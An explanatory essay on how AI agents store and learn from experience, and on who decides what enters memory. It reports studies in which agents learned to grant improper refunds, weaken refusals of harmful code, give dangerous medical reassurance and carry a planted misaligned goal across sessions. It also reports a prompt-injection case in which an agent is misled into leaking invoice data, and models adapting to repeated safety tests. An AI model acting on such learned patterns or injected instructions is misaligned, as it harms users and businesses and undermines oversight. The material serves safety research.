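# How People Can Choose What an AI Remembers and Learns From

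## Where a person can decide what an AI keeps

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a payment system, and working from the results. Most current agents run on a large language model, which by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Developers deal with this by giving the agent a memory or by retraining the model on what happened in use. Both methods use experience, which here means a record of something the system did or was told, with its outcome if known.

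Much of an agent's experience is not worth keeping, and some of it does harm if kept. A fixed rule, the agent itself, another program or a person can decide what to keep. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored material than on governing it or taking it back.

### One refund, from the event to its later effect

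Suppose an agent answers customers' mail for an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp never arrived and asks for a refund. The courier's record shows the customer's signature, and the shop's policy doesn't allow refunds for orders that customers have signed for. The agent refunds the customer anyway, and the customer leaves a five-star rating.

The lamp example is invented, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar. They ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it acted as if refunds bring high ratings.

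In the shop, the software writes a log of the customer's message, the order record, the payment and the rating. A log is too long and noisy to reread before every task, so a program, often the same language model, extracts candidate memories, which are short items proposed for keeping. It might extract "Customer 4417 received a refund for a lamp on 3 March" and "Quick refunds lead to top ratings". If both are accepted, they go into the memory store, which is text or data outside the model that the agent reads in later sessions. Weeks later, another customer complains about a slow delivery without asking for money. A search of the store finds the memory about quick refunds and adds it to the model's prompt, and the agent offers a refund.

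Du writes the cycle in two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U\big(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t\big)$$

The subscript *t* counts steps. In the upper line, *x* is the new input (the customer's mail), *M* is the current memory store, *R* is retrieval, which picks out the entries relevant to *x*, and *g* is the agent's current goals. The policy π, in practice the language model with its weights θ, turns all of this into an action *a*, here the refund. The lower line produces the next state of the store from the old store, the input, the action, the outside world's response *o* (the payment went through) and any reward-like signal *r* (the five stars). *U* is whatever does the updating. In a well-designed system, it not only appends entries but also summarises them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. Du warns that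 one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps because each line feeds the other.

The weights θ have no subscript *t* because the model doesn't change in these two lines, and all the learning happens through changes to *M*. Retraining adds another update, in which feedback on past actions changes θ too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in language-model agents as using past interactions and feedback to update the agent's stored state, the model's parameters, or both.

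Designers have borrowed psychology's names for the contents of memory. Episodic memory holds events, such as what happened with a particular customer and lamp on a particular date. Semantic memory holds facts and generalisations that aren't tied to any one event, such as the length of the shop's return period. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as a script that files a return with the courier.

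Much can go wrong when an agent generalises from events. Du describes a support agent that condenses hundreds of returns into a rule about which damaged goods qualify for express replacement, and calls this kind of step fragile and hard to validate. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of memory, includes a case much like the lamp, in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels. Those refunds may all have been correct, but the agent extends them to goods that customers signed for.

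### Readable text or changed weights

The lesson from the lamp can end up in the memory store or in the weights, and a person has far more control over it in the store. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "explicit memory" for external storage, which developers can update without retraining, and "implicit memory" for what is stored in the model's parameters.

*Using agent memory*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, describes a working example of a readable store. The store holds up to 2,000 text documents of up to 100 kB each, which the agent reads and edits as ordinary files. A person can open the same documents and correct or delete a sentence. Every change adds a version to the store's history, so a developer can find out which session wrote a lesson about refunds, and when, and can copy the earlier text back. Older versions may disappear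 after 30 days unless the developer exports them. A developer can also attach a store as read-only, which prevents the agent from writing to it.

Deleting text from an agent's memory can remove what the agent learned. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that Eko, an agent that learns by writing notes to itself, loses a skill when the corresponding technique is deleted from its notes. This result comes from one agent with a well-organized memory. Ding and colleagues point out that in a memory with several layers, a deleted record can survive in material the system derived from it earlier. Editing the memory also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

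Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, stores what its coding model, Composer, learns from users in the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with users, turns the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the updated model and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours.

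A model can use what it has learned in this way without searching a store, and may apply it to cases unlike the ones it was trained on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives this as the advantage of using weights for stable, well-tested skills. It also warns that an experience spread across weights is difficult to localise, and much harder to trace to its source or delete than one in an external store. If the model was trained on the refund conversation along with ten thousand others, the shop would have no written entry to read and would probably discover the lesson by seeing the model give refunds.

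Removing what a model has learned is the subject of a research field called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. Approximate methods require less computation, but they may only suppress a behaviour while traces of the data remain. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that information targeted by unlearning can be recovered directly from a model's output scores, with no further training and no access to its internal representations. A developer who saved a copy of the model from before the update can go back to it, but that undoes everything the update taught, including the refund lesson.

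### Selection without people

Automatic selection of experience is older than language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, in which the program stores its recent steps and trains on them more than once. DQN, a program from the 2010s that learned to play Atari video games, kept its last million steps and drew from them at random, so that each came up about eight times. It chose which steps to keep only by recency, dropping the oldest as new ones arrived.

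Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced the random draw with a preference for surprise. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward received, *V(s)* the value the program had predicted for the situation it was in, *V(s′)* the value it predicts for the situation it landed in, and γ a discount on the future. The chance of replaying step *i* is

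$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

with a priority *p* that grows with the absolute size of δ. Setting α to zero gives back the random draw. A variant that ranked steps by the size of δ raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100% is human level. The method remains in use, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries it over to language models.

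Replay by surprise has a technical weakness, which *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) tries to repair. A large error may reflect randomness, from which there is nothing to learn. The shop has a different problem. Suppose the agent expected three stars for the lamp and got five. Leaving future rewards aside, δ is +2. Suppose it also turned down another improper claim, again expected three stars, and got one, so δ is −2. Both cases get the same priority because only the absolute size counts, and neither number reflects the shop's refund policy. What the program then learns from a replayed step depends on the reward, which here is the customer's pleasure at being paid. On Atari the researchers could ignore all this, since the game's score was by definition what they wanted. They also took the contents of the memory as given and chose only what to replay from it. Replay by surprise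 or recency doesn't take into account whether people want an experience repeated.

### The gate, and who acts on it

The gate is the step that keeps, changes or drops a candidate. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) formally defines it for text memories as a function that takes candidate facts and the context they came from, then returns 1 for each fact to store and 0 for each fact to drop. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) also allows a candidate to update an older entry that it supersedes. When experience is used to update the model's weights, the gate determines which conversations enter training and with what reward. A gate can let in something harmful or wrong (a false accept) or drop something useful (a false reject).

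Both of these published gates are automatic. The admission-control system, for instance, scores each candidate for usefulness, reliability, redundancy, timeliness and persistence, and compares the total with a threshold. None of these scores shows whether the shop's owner would want the refund repeated. To judge that, the gate needs a reviewer whose judgement it applies. The reviewer may be a user, a developer or a hired rater. How much of the lamp case the reviewer sees depends on the stage at which they get involved.

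In the most direct arrangement, a person reviews every candidate before the AI keeps it. The shop's manager sees "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" and can keep it, drop it or rewrite it, perhaps as "Check the courier's signature record before refunding a missing parcel". The manager's decision depends heavily on what else is on the screen. The original sentence is true, at least for this customer, so a manager who can't see the courier's record alongside it has little reason to object.

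Alternatively, the manager could have written a rule months earlier to store delivery problems but never lessons about when to pay out. A program applies the rule to each candidate memory, so the manager never sees the one about the lamp. Du considers such hard-coded rules predictable and easy to debug, but says they don't account for context. This rule keeps out the bad lesson, but it would also keep out the useful note about checking signatures.

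In feedback-based selection, people rate or correct the agent's behaviour, and the system keeps or reinforces the experiences that drew good reactions. These people, such as the customer who presses five stars or the colleague in accounts who reverses the payment, may never see a memory. The customer with the lamp took part, most likely without knowing it, by rating the service received. That rating did not reflect the shop's interest in not paying for delivered lamps.

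People cannot react to everything a busy agent does, so a developer can collect human judgements on a sample of cases and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would score an output. Hired raters might compare pairs of replies to refund requests, one generous and one firm, and mark the better one. The reward model then scores the agent's replies in thousands of cases, including the lamp, and supplies the *r* in the loop. The raters' judgements apply to the lamp only as far as it resembles a case they saw. If no pair they compared involved a courier's signature, the score for the lamp reply is an extrapolation.

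A person can also step in after the AI has stored or learned from an experience. If the manager notices that refunds have doubled, they can search the stored memories for "refund" and correct or delete what comes up. They can also review memories during consolidation, a later pass that merges, corrects and prunes them. When the AI learns by changing its weights, a person has to judge the new version by its test results and decide whether to release it, because the weights contain no sentence to search for. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests and releases it if the results are good. If the shop tested its own model this way, and no test involved a parcel that the customer had signed for, the refund lesson would go unnoticed and reach all the shop's customers at once.

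## What happens when an AI keeps everything

The shop could avoid this reviewing by letting its agent store every case and search for the useful ones, but the agent might perform worse. Storage costs little, and an agent with two thousand refund requests on file has probably seen something like the next one. However, when Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, two did clearly worse when they kept everything than when they added nothing to a small starting memory.

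### Three agents and four policies

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing code that searches a database. AgentDriver plans the path of a self-driving car. The CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic from internet-connected devices and picks the type of attack from a list of 34. Each agent has a memory of examples, which pair past tasks with what an agent did about them. For every new task, the software adds the most similar examples to the prompt: four for health records, one for driving, and three for network intrusion. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

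Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for handling the new example that each finished task produces. Fixed memory discards all new examples, so the agent works only from those it started with. Keep-all stores every one. The third policy stores an example only if a language model judges it good enough. For driving, the judge checked whether the path led roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. For health records, the only check was whether the model had signalled that the task was finished. The fourth policy uses a strict evaluator, which stores an example only if the output matches the known correct answer.

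The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right and the number of entries in its memory at the end. The tasks were 2,392 questions about health records, 2,000 traffic situations and 1,200 samples of network traffic.

| Policy | Health records: score | Entries | Driving: score | Entries | Network intrusion: score | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 100 | 40.53 | 180 | 60.25 | 100 |
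| Keep all | 13.04 | 2,411 | 32.48 | 2,125 | 60.00 | 1,300 |
| Language-model judge | 31.35 | 1,881 | 37.03 | 1,161 | 60.67 | 1,083 |
| Strict evaluator | 38.86 | 1,012 | 50.94 | 1,178 | 63.33 | 860 |

The health-records agent scored almost four points lower when it kept everything than it did with fixed memory, and the driving agent scored eight points lower. For network intrusion, the gap was three answers out of 1,200, which is too small to support a conclusion. During the runs, the keep-all scores stayed flat or fell, while scores under the strict evaluator kept rising. Xiong and colleagues saw the same rise when they repeated the driving test with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but they didn't include the keep-all policy in those repeats.

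The language-model judge had mixed results. With it, the health-records agent answered about 750 questions correctly, but the judge let nearly 1,800 new examples into memory, so more than half of them must have been wrong. The agent still scored almost twice as high as it did with a fixed memory. In driving, the agent did worse with the judge than with a fixed memory. The 180 starting examples there came with correct paths, and that small, error-free memory was hard to improve on.

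Xiong and colleagues label the strict evaluator "human", but no person took part. They considered it infeasible to have a person judge every run, so they simulated the verdict by comparing the output with the correct answer. For health records and network intrusion, a program checked whether the output contained the right answer. For driving, the path had to lie within a set distance of the reference path, and the final score used the same distance to count successes. The gains over fixed memory were 22 points for health records, 10 for driving and 3 for network intrusion. Because the evaluator had the correct answers, these are roughly the gains a near-perfect evaluator would bring. Real reviewers rarely have the answer in front of them. The shop's manager has the courier's record and the refund policy, if the screen shows them, and will sometimes misread them.

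### How one stored error spreads

Keeping everything does harm because language models imitate the examples in their prompts. Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the past task retrieved from memory, and how similar the two outputs were. For the health-records agent, they compared outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. In all three agents, the outputs became more similar as the tasks did, a pattern they call experience-following. The pattern gets stronger as memory grows, because a larger store is more likely to contain a near-duplicate of the next task.

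That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers anyway. A second experiment, on the driving agent, tests the cause more directly. Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples as before but replaced the path stored in each with the correct one. Performance improved at once under every policy that had been adding the agent's own runs. The gap between the ordinary agent and the one given corrected paths kept widening under keep-all and the language-model judge, but it closed under the strict evaluator, where the ordinary agent was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks. In a further test, they added random noise to the starting examples, and performance fell quickly within 500 tasks although nothing new entered the memory.

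They call this error propagation. Suppose the driving agent takes a bend too wide and stores the run. At the next similar bend, the search retrieves that run, and the agent steers much the same way and stores the result too. The store now holds two bad examples for such bends, so the search is more likely to return one. In the shop, one refund for a signed-for parcel could likewise become the model for a second and a third.

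The number of entries mattered less than their quality. After Xiong and colleagues replaced the errors, keep-all and the judge's policy performed about equally well, although keep-all stored far more entries. Some examples were also poor guides for tasks that looked similar, and using a strict evaluator to find and delete them later improved the results further.

Keeping raw records looks better with newer models. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. After ten rounds of practice, the agents faced tasks they hadn't practised on. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents that stored all their runs, each with its outcome, succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with about 41% for ReAct, a plain agent that carries nothing over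 between tasks. This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, because the fixed-memory agents of Xiong and colleagues started with worked examples and ReAct has none. The recorded outcomes may also have helped, since a model can treat a run differently if it sees that the run failed.

Stored conclusions caused the trouble in these newer tests. Agents that kept rules and summaries drawn from their runs, instead of the runs themselves, averaged 49.0%, and agents that kept both averaged 49.3%. Llama-4-Scout solved 7.2% of the science tasks with both in memory, fewer than the 9.4% it solved with no memory at all. Wang and colleagues then compared two agents that wrote themselves guidance for each task. One threw the guidance away afterwards, and the other stored it for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent that threw it away succeeded on 54.7% of the household tasks, against 26.7% for the one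 that stored it. In shopping, the figures were 46.3% and 34.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, storing the guidance lowered success by less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% in shopping.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to "error reproduction." A faulty rule influences a run, the agent records the run, and a later summary of the records produces the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't prevent this, because the records of the runs it influenced remain. If the shop's manager deletes "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" but leaves forty records of refunds with five-star ratings, the next summary may well produce the sentence again. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the losses. Wang and colleagues found statistical associations between earlier and later faulty rules, which fit the explanation but don't establish the cause.

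### Keeping, removing or correcting a wrong lesson

The experiments so far compare whole policies, but *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also measures the effect of single wrong lessons. The paper is mainly about Execute-Distill-Verify, a procedure in which several language models check each other's lessons before storage. It addresses the problem that an agent looking back on its own mistake may explain the mistake away and store the explanation as advice. In one example, an airline agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it did things in the wrong order and stores the advice to change the order and try again.

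Zhu and colleagues call this a self-confirmation trap. They let an agent write lessons from its own runs in simulated retail service and store them without screening. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each lesson, compared the lessons with records of the runs and found that 22% endorsed an error the agent had made. The sample covered only tasks with at least one failed run, so the share over all tasks would presumably be lower.

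To test single lessons, Zhu and colleagues found new retail tasks for which the ordinary search retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap. They ran these tasks with the wrong lesson left in the prompt, with it removed and not replaced, and with its false claim corrected without giving away the answer to the task. Each condition had 60 runs, and the other retrieved memories and their order stayed the same. The annotators who judged whether the error had come back did not know which condition they were judging.

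| Condition | Runs in which the error recurred | Runs in which the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lesson kept | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson prevented some of the errors, but the model still made the same mistake in 30% of the runs that had no bad advice. A correction could therefore work better than a deletion, because it warns the model about a mistake it is prone to make anyway. In the shop, this is a reason to replace the sentence about quick refunds with one about checking signatures, at least when the manager knows the right advice.

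Zhu and colleagues selected these cases because a wrong lesson had already reached the prompt. The numbers therefore indicate how much effect such a lesson can have once the search retrieves it, but not how often that happens. The 60 runs include repeated tasks. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different tasks there were, and they don't claim statistical significance.

Another of their tests varied the number of lessons the search returned. Without any memory, a model succeeded on 78.1% of the tasks. The test included lessons from ReasoningBank, an earlier method in which the agent assesses its own successes and failures. With those lessons, the model succeeded on 82.5% of the tasks when the search returned one lesson, 81.0% with two and 79.3% with three. With lessons that had passed the models' cross-checking, its score rose from 86.0% with one to 88.6% with three. Wrong advice may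 explain ReasoningBank's decline, but irrelevant advice or a longer prompt could have had the same effect.

### Memory and an agent that has passed its tests

A more serious worry than failed tasks is that an agent with memory keeps changing after its developers have tested it for safety and released it. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change an agent's alignment, or how well its goals and behaviour fit what its developers intended.

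Herd argues that developers have a strong incentive to give their agents memory, since even a person who could learn nothing new would be hard to employ in an office. But what an agent learns changes how it understands the world, and therefore how it applies its goals. For example, an agent with the goal of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion. The wording of its goals would stay the same, but the agent would now apply them to those animals or AI systems too. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killed animals. Developers would like to block such conclusions, but Herd thinks it is difficult to separate them neatly from the learning that makes the agent useful.

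All of this is theoretical, and Herd describes the evidence from existing systems as anecdotal: reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and of long conversations between language models that ended in radical declarations. Herd had not tried to reproduce them. To study the question, Herd suggests putting simple agents with a memory in a simulated text world and observing how their beliefs develop.

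Experiments support the claim that stored or accumulated text changes how a model behaves while its weights stay the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs and behaviour shifted as text built up in the prompt. Its tests included debate, persuasion and ordinary reading. In the reading tests, the shifts were small at first and grew with longer and more coherent material.

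Shao and colleagues, whose simulated customer-service agent learned to hand out refunds, also tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It fixed software bugs for three rounds and drew strategies from the work. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers also told it to treat memories as reference only and decide independently, it refused 66.9%.

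They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the agent's memory showed that a certain kind of action had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rewarded pattern against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of the cases. Without the memories, no model did so in any case. Since the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the figures measure how far models can be misled and are weak evidence of how they behave in everyday use.

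Even an accurate memory can have this kind of effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues stored preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience, then gave agents professional tasks to which the preferences didn't apply. The preferences led the agents to fill in worse settings when they used tools. Across eight models, 38–83% of settings were worse, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to bring the problem out, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

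*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without memory through the same streams of ordinary emails. The agents with memory committed more safety violations. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the memory growing, because the mix of emails also changed over time.

None of these experiments found an agent adopting and keeping a new goal of its own, but they do show that safety tests on a model with an empty memory can give a wrong impression of the same model a few months into its work. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the slides of a keynote first given in 2025, makes this the central problem for models that keep learning. Developers run their safety tests on a fixed model and cannot assume the results still apply once it changes. Chan asks the audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model that updates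 every minute. Constantly repeating the full tests would cost too much, and a model tested repeatedly in the same way may also adapt to the tests, so that its results improve while its behaviour elsewhere does not.

Chan is mostly concerned with changes to a model's weights, but Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, extend the point to the memory features that people already use. They want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour develops over a long series of experiences, as well as its state at release. Chan also lists less demanding checks that could run during use. One is a classifier that watches the agent's outputs. Another tests whether behaviour stays the same when it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws have changed. Chan thinks these checks probably won't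 be enough by themselves, and nobody had yet applied them to continual learning.

Opinions differ on how far an agent's goals would move. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues, including Herd, suspect that agents will at some point reconsider their goals. The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, takes two objections seriously. Agents may only ever reflect on how to reach their goals, without questioning the goals themselves, or their original training may give them motives good enough to survive reflection. The post treats the matter as open and proposes experiments, such as training a model with two conflicting goals and seeing what it does when both apply at once. In a comment on the post *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, Herd reports becoming "somewhat more optimistic" about aligning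 such models since writing the 2025 piece, though still not very optimistic.

### Memory that people can read

People can also monitor memory that is stored as text. If an agent writes down that "people" includes AI systems, a person or program checking the file can find and delete the sentence before the agent acts on it.

On this basis, *Angles of attack* makes its main recommendation, that future agents keep their memories in ordinary language, write them only through explicit, visible steps, and let people edit them freely and undo updates. The paper predicts that some knowledge will be more efficient to store in weights, but encourages researchers to shift the balance towards text where they can. It also predicts that an early lead for text will last, because developers will build tools around readable memories and come to rely on them for finding faults.

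I found no measurements of whether readers would spot the dangerous entries, and several of the experiments above suggest they would miss some.

A record that a user prefers to save money is true, harmless to read and likely to pass any review. It does damage only when the agent applies it where it doesn't belong. The coding agent learned the strategies that weakened its refusals from fixing software bugs, so someone checking them for advice about harmful requests might well have found none.

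Obvious entries can also persist if nobody removes them. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) had a misaligned agent write a goal into memory, then ran up to 100 unrelated sessions that could add entries but not delete any. In five of the eight settings where the memory grew substantially, later agents still acted on the goal almost every time. The paper's full title includes the claim that auditing or disabling memory "is not enough".

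Monitoring also becomes harder as the store grows. The health-records agent ended with 2,411 entries when it kept everything and 1,012 under the strict evaluator. At a minute per entry, a person would need about forty hours to read the larger store and seventeen to read the smaller one.

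## Approving each memory before it is stored

People can judge each memory when the agent proposes it, so they don't have to read thousands of entries at once. The agent drafts a memory, and the software holds it until a person approves, edits or discards it. Only approved text enters the store that later sessions search.

### From draft to stored memory

Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes this step in the company's coding agent. The agent used to write memories by itself, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Unnecessary and low-quality entries piled up, and users and Augment's own teams objected. The agent now drafts a memory when it finds something that seems useful beyond the current session, such as a project's long-term goal or a decision from a debugging session. The summary of the agent's turn then shows "1 Pending Memory". Clicking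 it opens a review screen inside the chat, where the user can approve, rewrite or discard the draft. The company found it harder to show the drafts without disrupting the conversation than to create them. It doesn't report how many drafts users open, change or reject.

Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* shows developers how to build an agent that searches a collection of documents and adds to it. The language model does this by writing a short program. In the example, the program searches for "onboarding steps" and, if it finds nothing, tries to save a new document called onboarding.md. The search runs immediately, but when the program reaches the save, the software records the request as pending and stops before uploading anything. The software keeps the request even while the agent is inactive, so the request can wait for a long time.

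If a person approves, the software replays the program, reuses the recorded search result and uploads the document, which becomes searchable a few seconds later. If the person rejects the request, the program ends without saving. A developer can also undo an approved save, which deletes the document. The tutorial has no way to edit a document before approval, so a reviewer who wants to keep only part of it has to reject it and ask for another.

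A draft memory awaiting approval stays out of later sessions, but the agent can still use the current conversation. In the shop, an agent that has just drafted "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" could keep being generous to the same customer for the rest of the conversation, even if the manager discards the draft the next morning.

ChatGPT, by contrast, stores most memories without asking. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something in only 4% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Users can review and delete memories only after ChatGPT has saved them.

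The 2,050 entries came from 65 people, so an approval step would have interrupted each person about 32 times on average. In the conversations that produced any memories, roughly one message in eleven led to one. Most drafts would be accurate, since Dash and colleagues found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. However, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure. With such entries, people would more often have to decide whether they wanted ChatGPT to keep them than whether they were true.

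### What users wanted to control

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about what they thought such a memory did and what they wanted from it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is how the shop's agent looks up its memories. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly students, and the interviews centred on ChatGPT.

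Many of them misunderstood the feature. Some thought memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became training data for the model, and one of them worried about this. A third group was closer to the truth and described a system that summarises conversations or picks out points to keep. Several said they didn't know how it worked, and one AI researcher had never used it. These beliefs would probably affect how people handle a pending memory. They have little reason to read it carefully if they expect it to vanish with the chat, and they may reject harmless facts if they expect them to end up in a public model.

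The participants wanted to decide what ChatGPT added to its memory, and one wanted to see the generated memory before deciding. One wanted to know which old memory a new one had replaced. Another imagined a warning icon that would show an update and let the user accept or reject it. They also asked for memories that would be deleted automatically after a set time, and for a list of what ChatGPT had inferred about them.

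Zhang and colleagues propose a "review and commit" step, in which each memory the system generates stays pending until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They did not build or test it. They acknowledge that more control can mean more mental effort and fatigue. One of their participants had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it, so people who want control may still not review memories regularly.

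People differ on when they want to give approval. In interviews with AI companion users for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another cared more about being able to mark stored memories as outdated or wrong, and didn't mention confirmation before each use.

### What the reviewer needs to see

To judge a draft memory, a reviewer needs to know where it came from, what else was happening at the time, where it should apply, how long it will stay true and which existing entry it would replace.

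The source matters because a draft can present a suggestion as a fact. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after conversations in which the user did not acknowledge some proposals. When such proposals reached memory, the agents recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. Suppose the shop's agent suggests delivery on Tuesdays, the customer ignores this, and the draft reads "Customer prefers Tuesday deliveries". The manager can't detect the mistake without seeing the conversation.

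Scope and expiry are the subject of Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*. They describe the decision about a memory as a choice between four actions:

$$g(h, u, c) \in \{P, E, V, C\}$$

Here *h* is the past conversation, *u* the candidate memory and *c* the later situation in which the agent might use it. The agent can store the memory (*P*, for persist), use it only for the present task (*E*, for ephemeral), verify it against an outside source (*V*) or clarify it with the user (*C*). "I always prefer dark mode" is worth storing. A request to use a certain citation style "for this report" applies only to that report. A restaurant that is open tonight may be closed next month, so the agent should check again. If "Make it like last time" could refer to several earlier documents, the agent should ask the user which one they mean. The user is the right person to ask about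 their own wishes, but has no special knowledge of the restaurant's hours.

A person approving a memory before storage has at most *h* and *u*, because the later situation hasn't happened yet. The decision can be difficult even when that situation is known. Li and colleagues gave annotators candidate memories based on real chats, together with a situation 30 days later. On the 35 items that both annotators considered usable, they chose the same action 74% of the time. They agreed on 94% of 70 invented items, so invented examples may make reviewing look easier than it is. After a third person settled the disagreements over the real chats, only 7 of the 36 final items were worth keeping permanently, and 21 were for one-time use.

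A memory's scope can also mean the part of a person's work it applies to. In a preliminary study for *MemoSync* (2026), 12 users of coding agents discussed which information was worth keeping and whether it should apply to them personally, to one project or to a single session. Simply approving a draft memory works poorly when it is right for only one project.

A short prompt leaves most of this out. Cloudflare's pending request contains the document's name, its content and identifiers for the program. Developers have to add a source, an expiry date or the text that a new document contradicts if they want the reviewer to see them. Prompts for approving an agent's actions are often just as bare. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such prompts, found that most of those in real products showed a raw command on a single line, which people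 without technical knowledge usually can't judge. Some prompts ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing information matters. Their experiment was about actions, but the problem resembles that of the lamp. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

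The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, each with a different kind of prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
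| Details, the user's instructions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further. The estimated effect was a 7.9-percentage-point drop in approvals of unsafe requests, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with both the arranged version and the log. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and the volunteers had plenty of reason to be suspicious.

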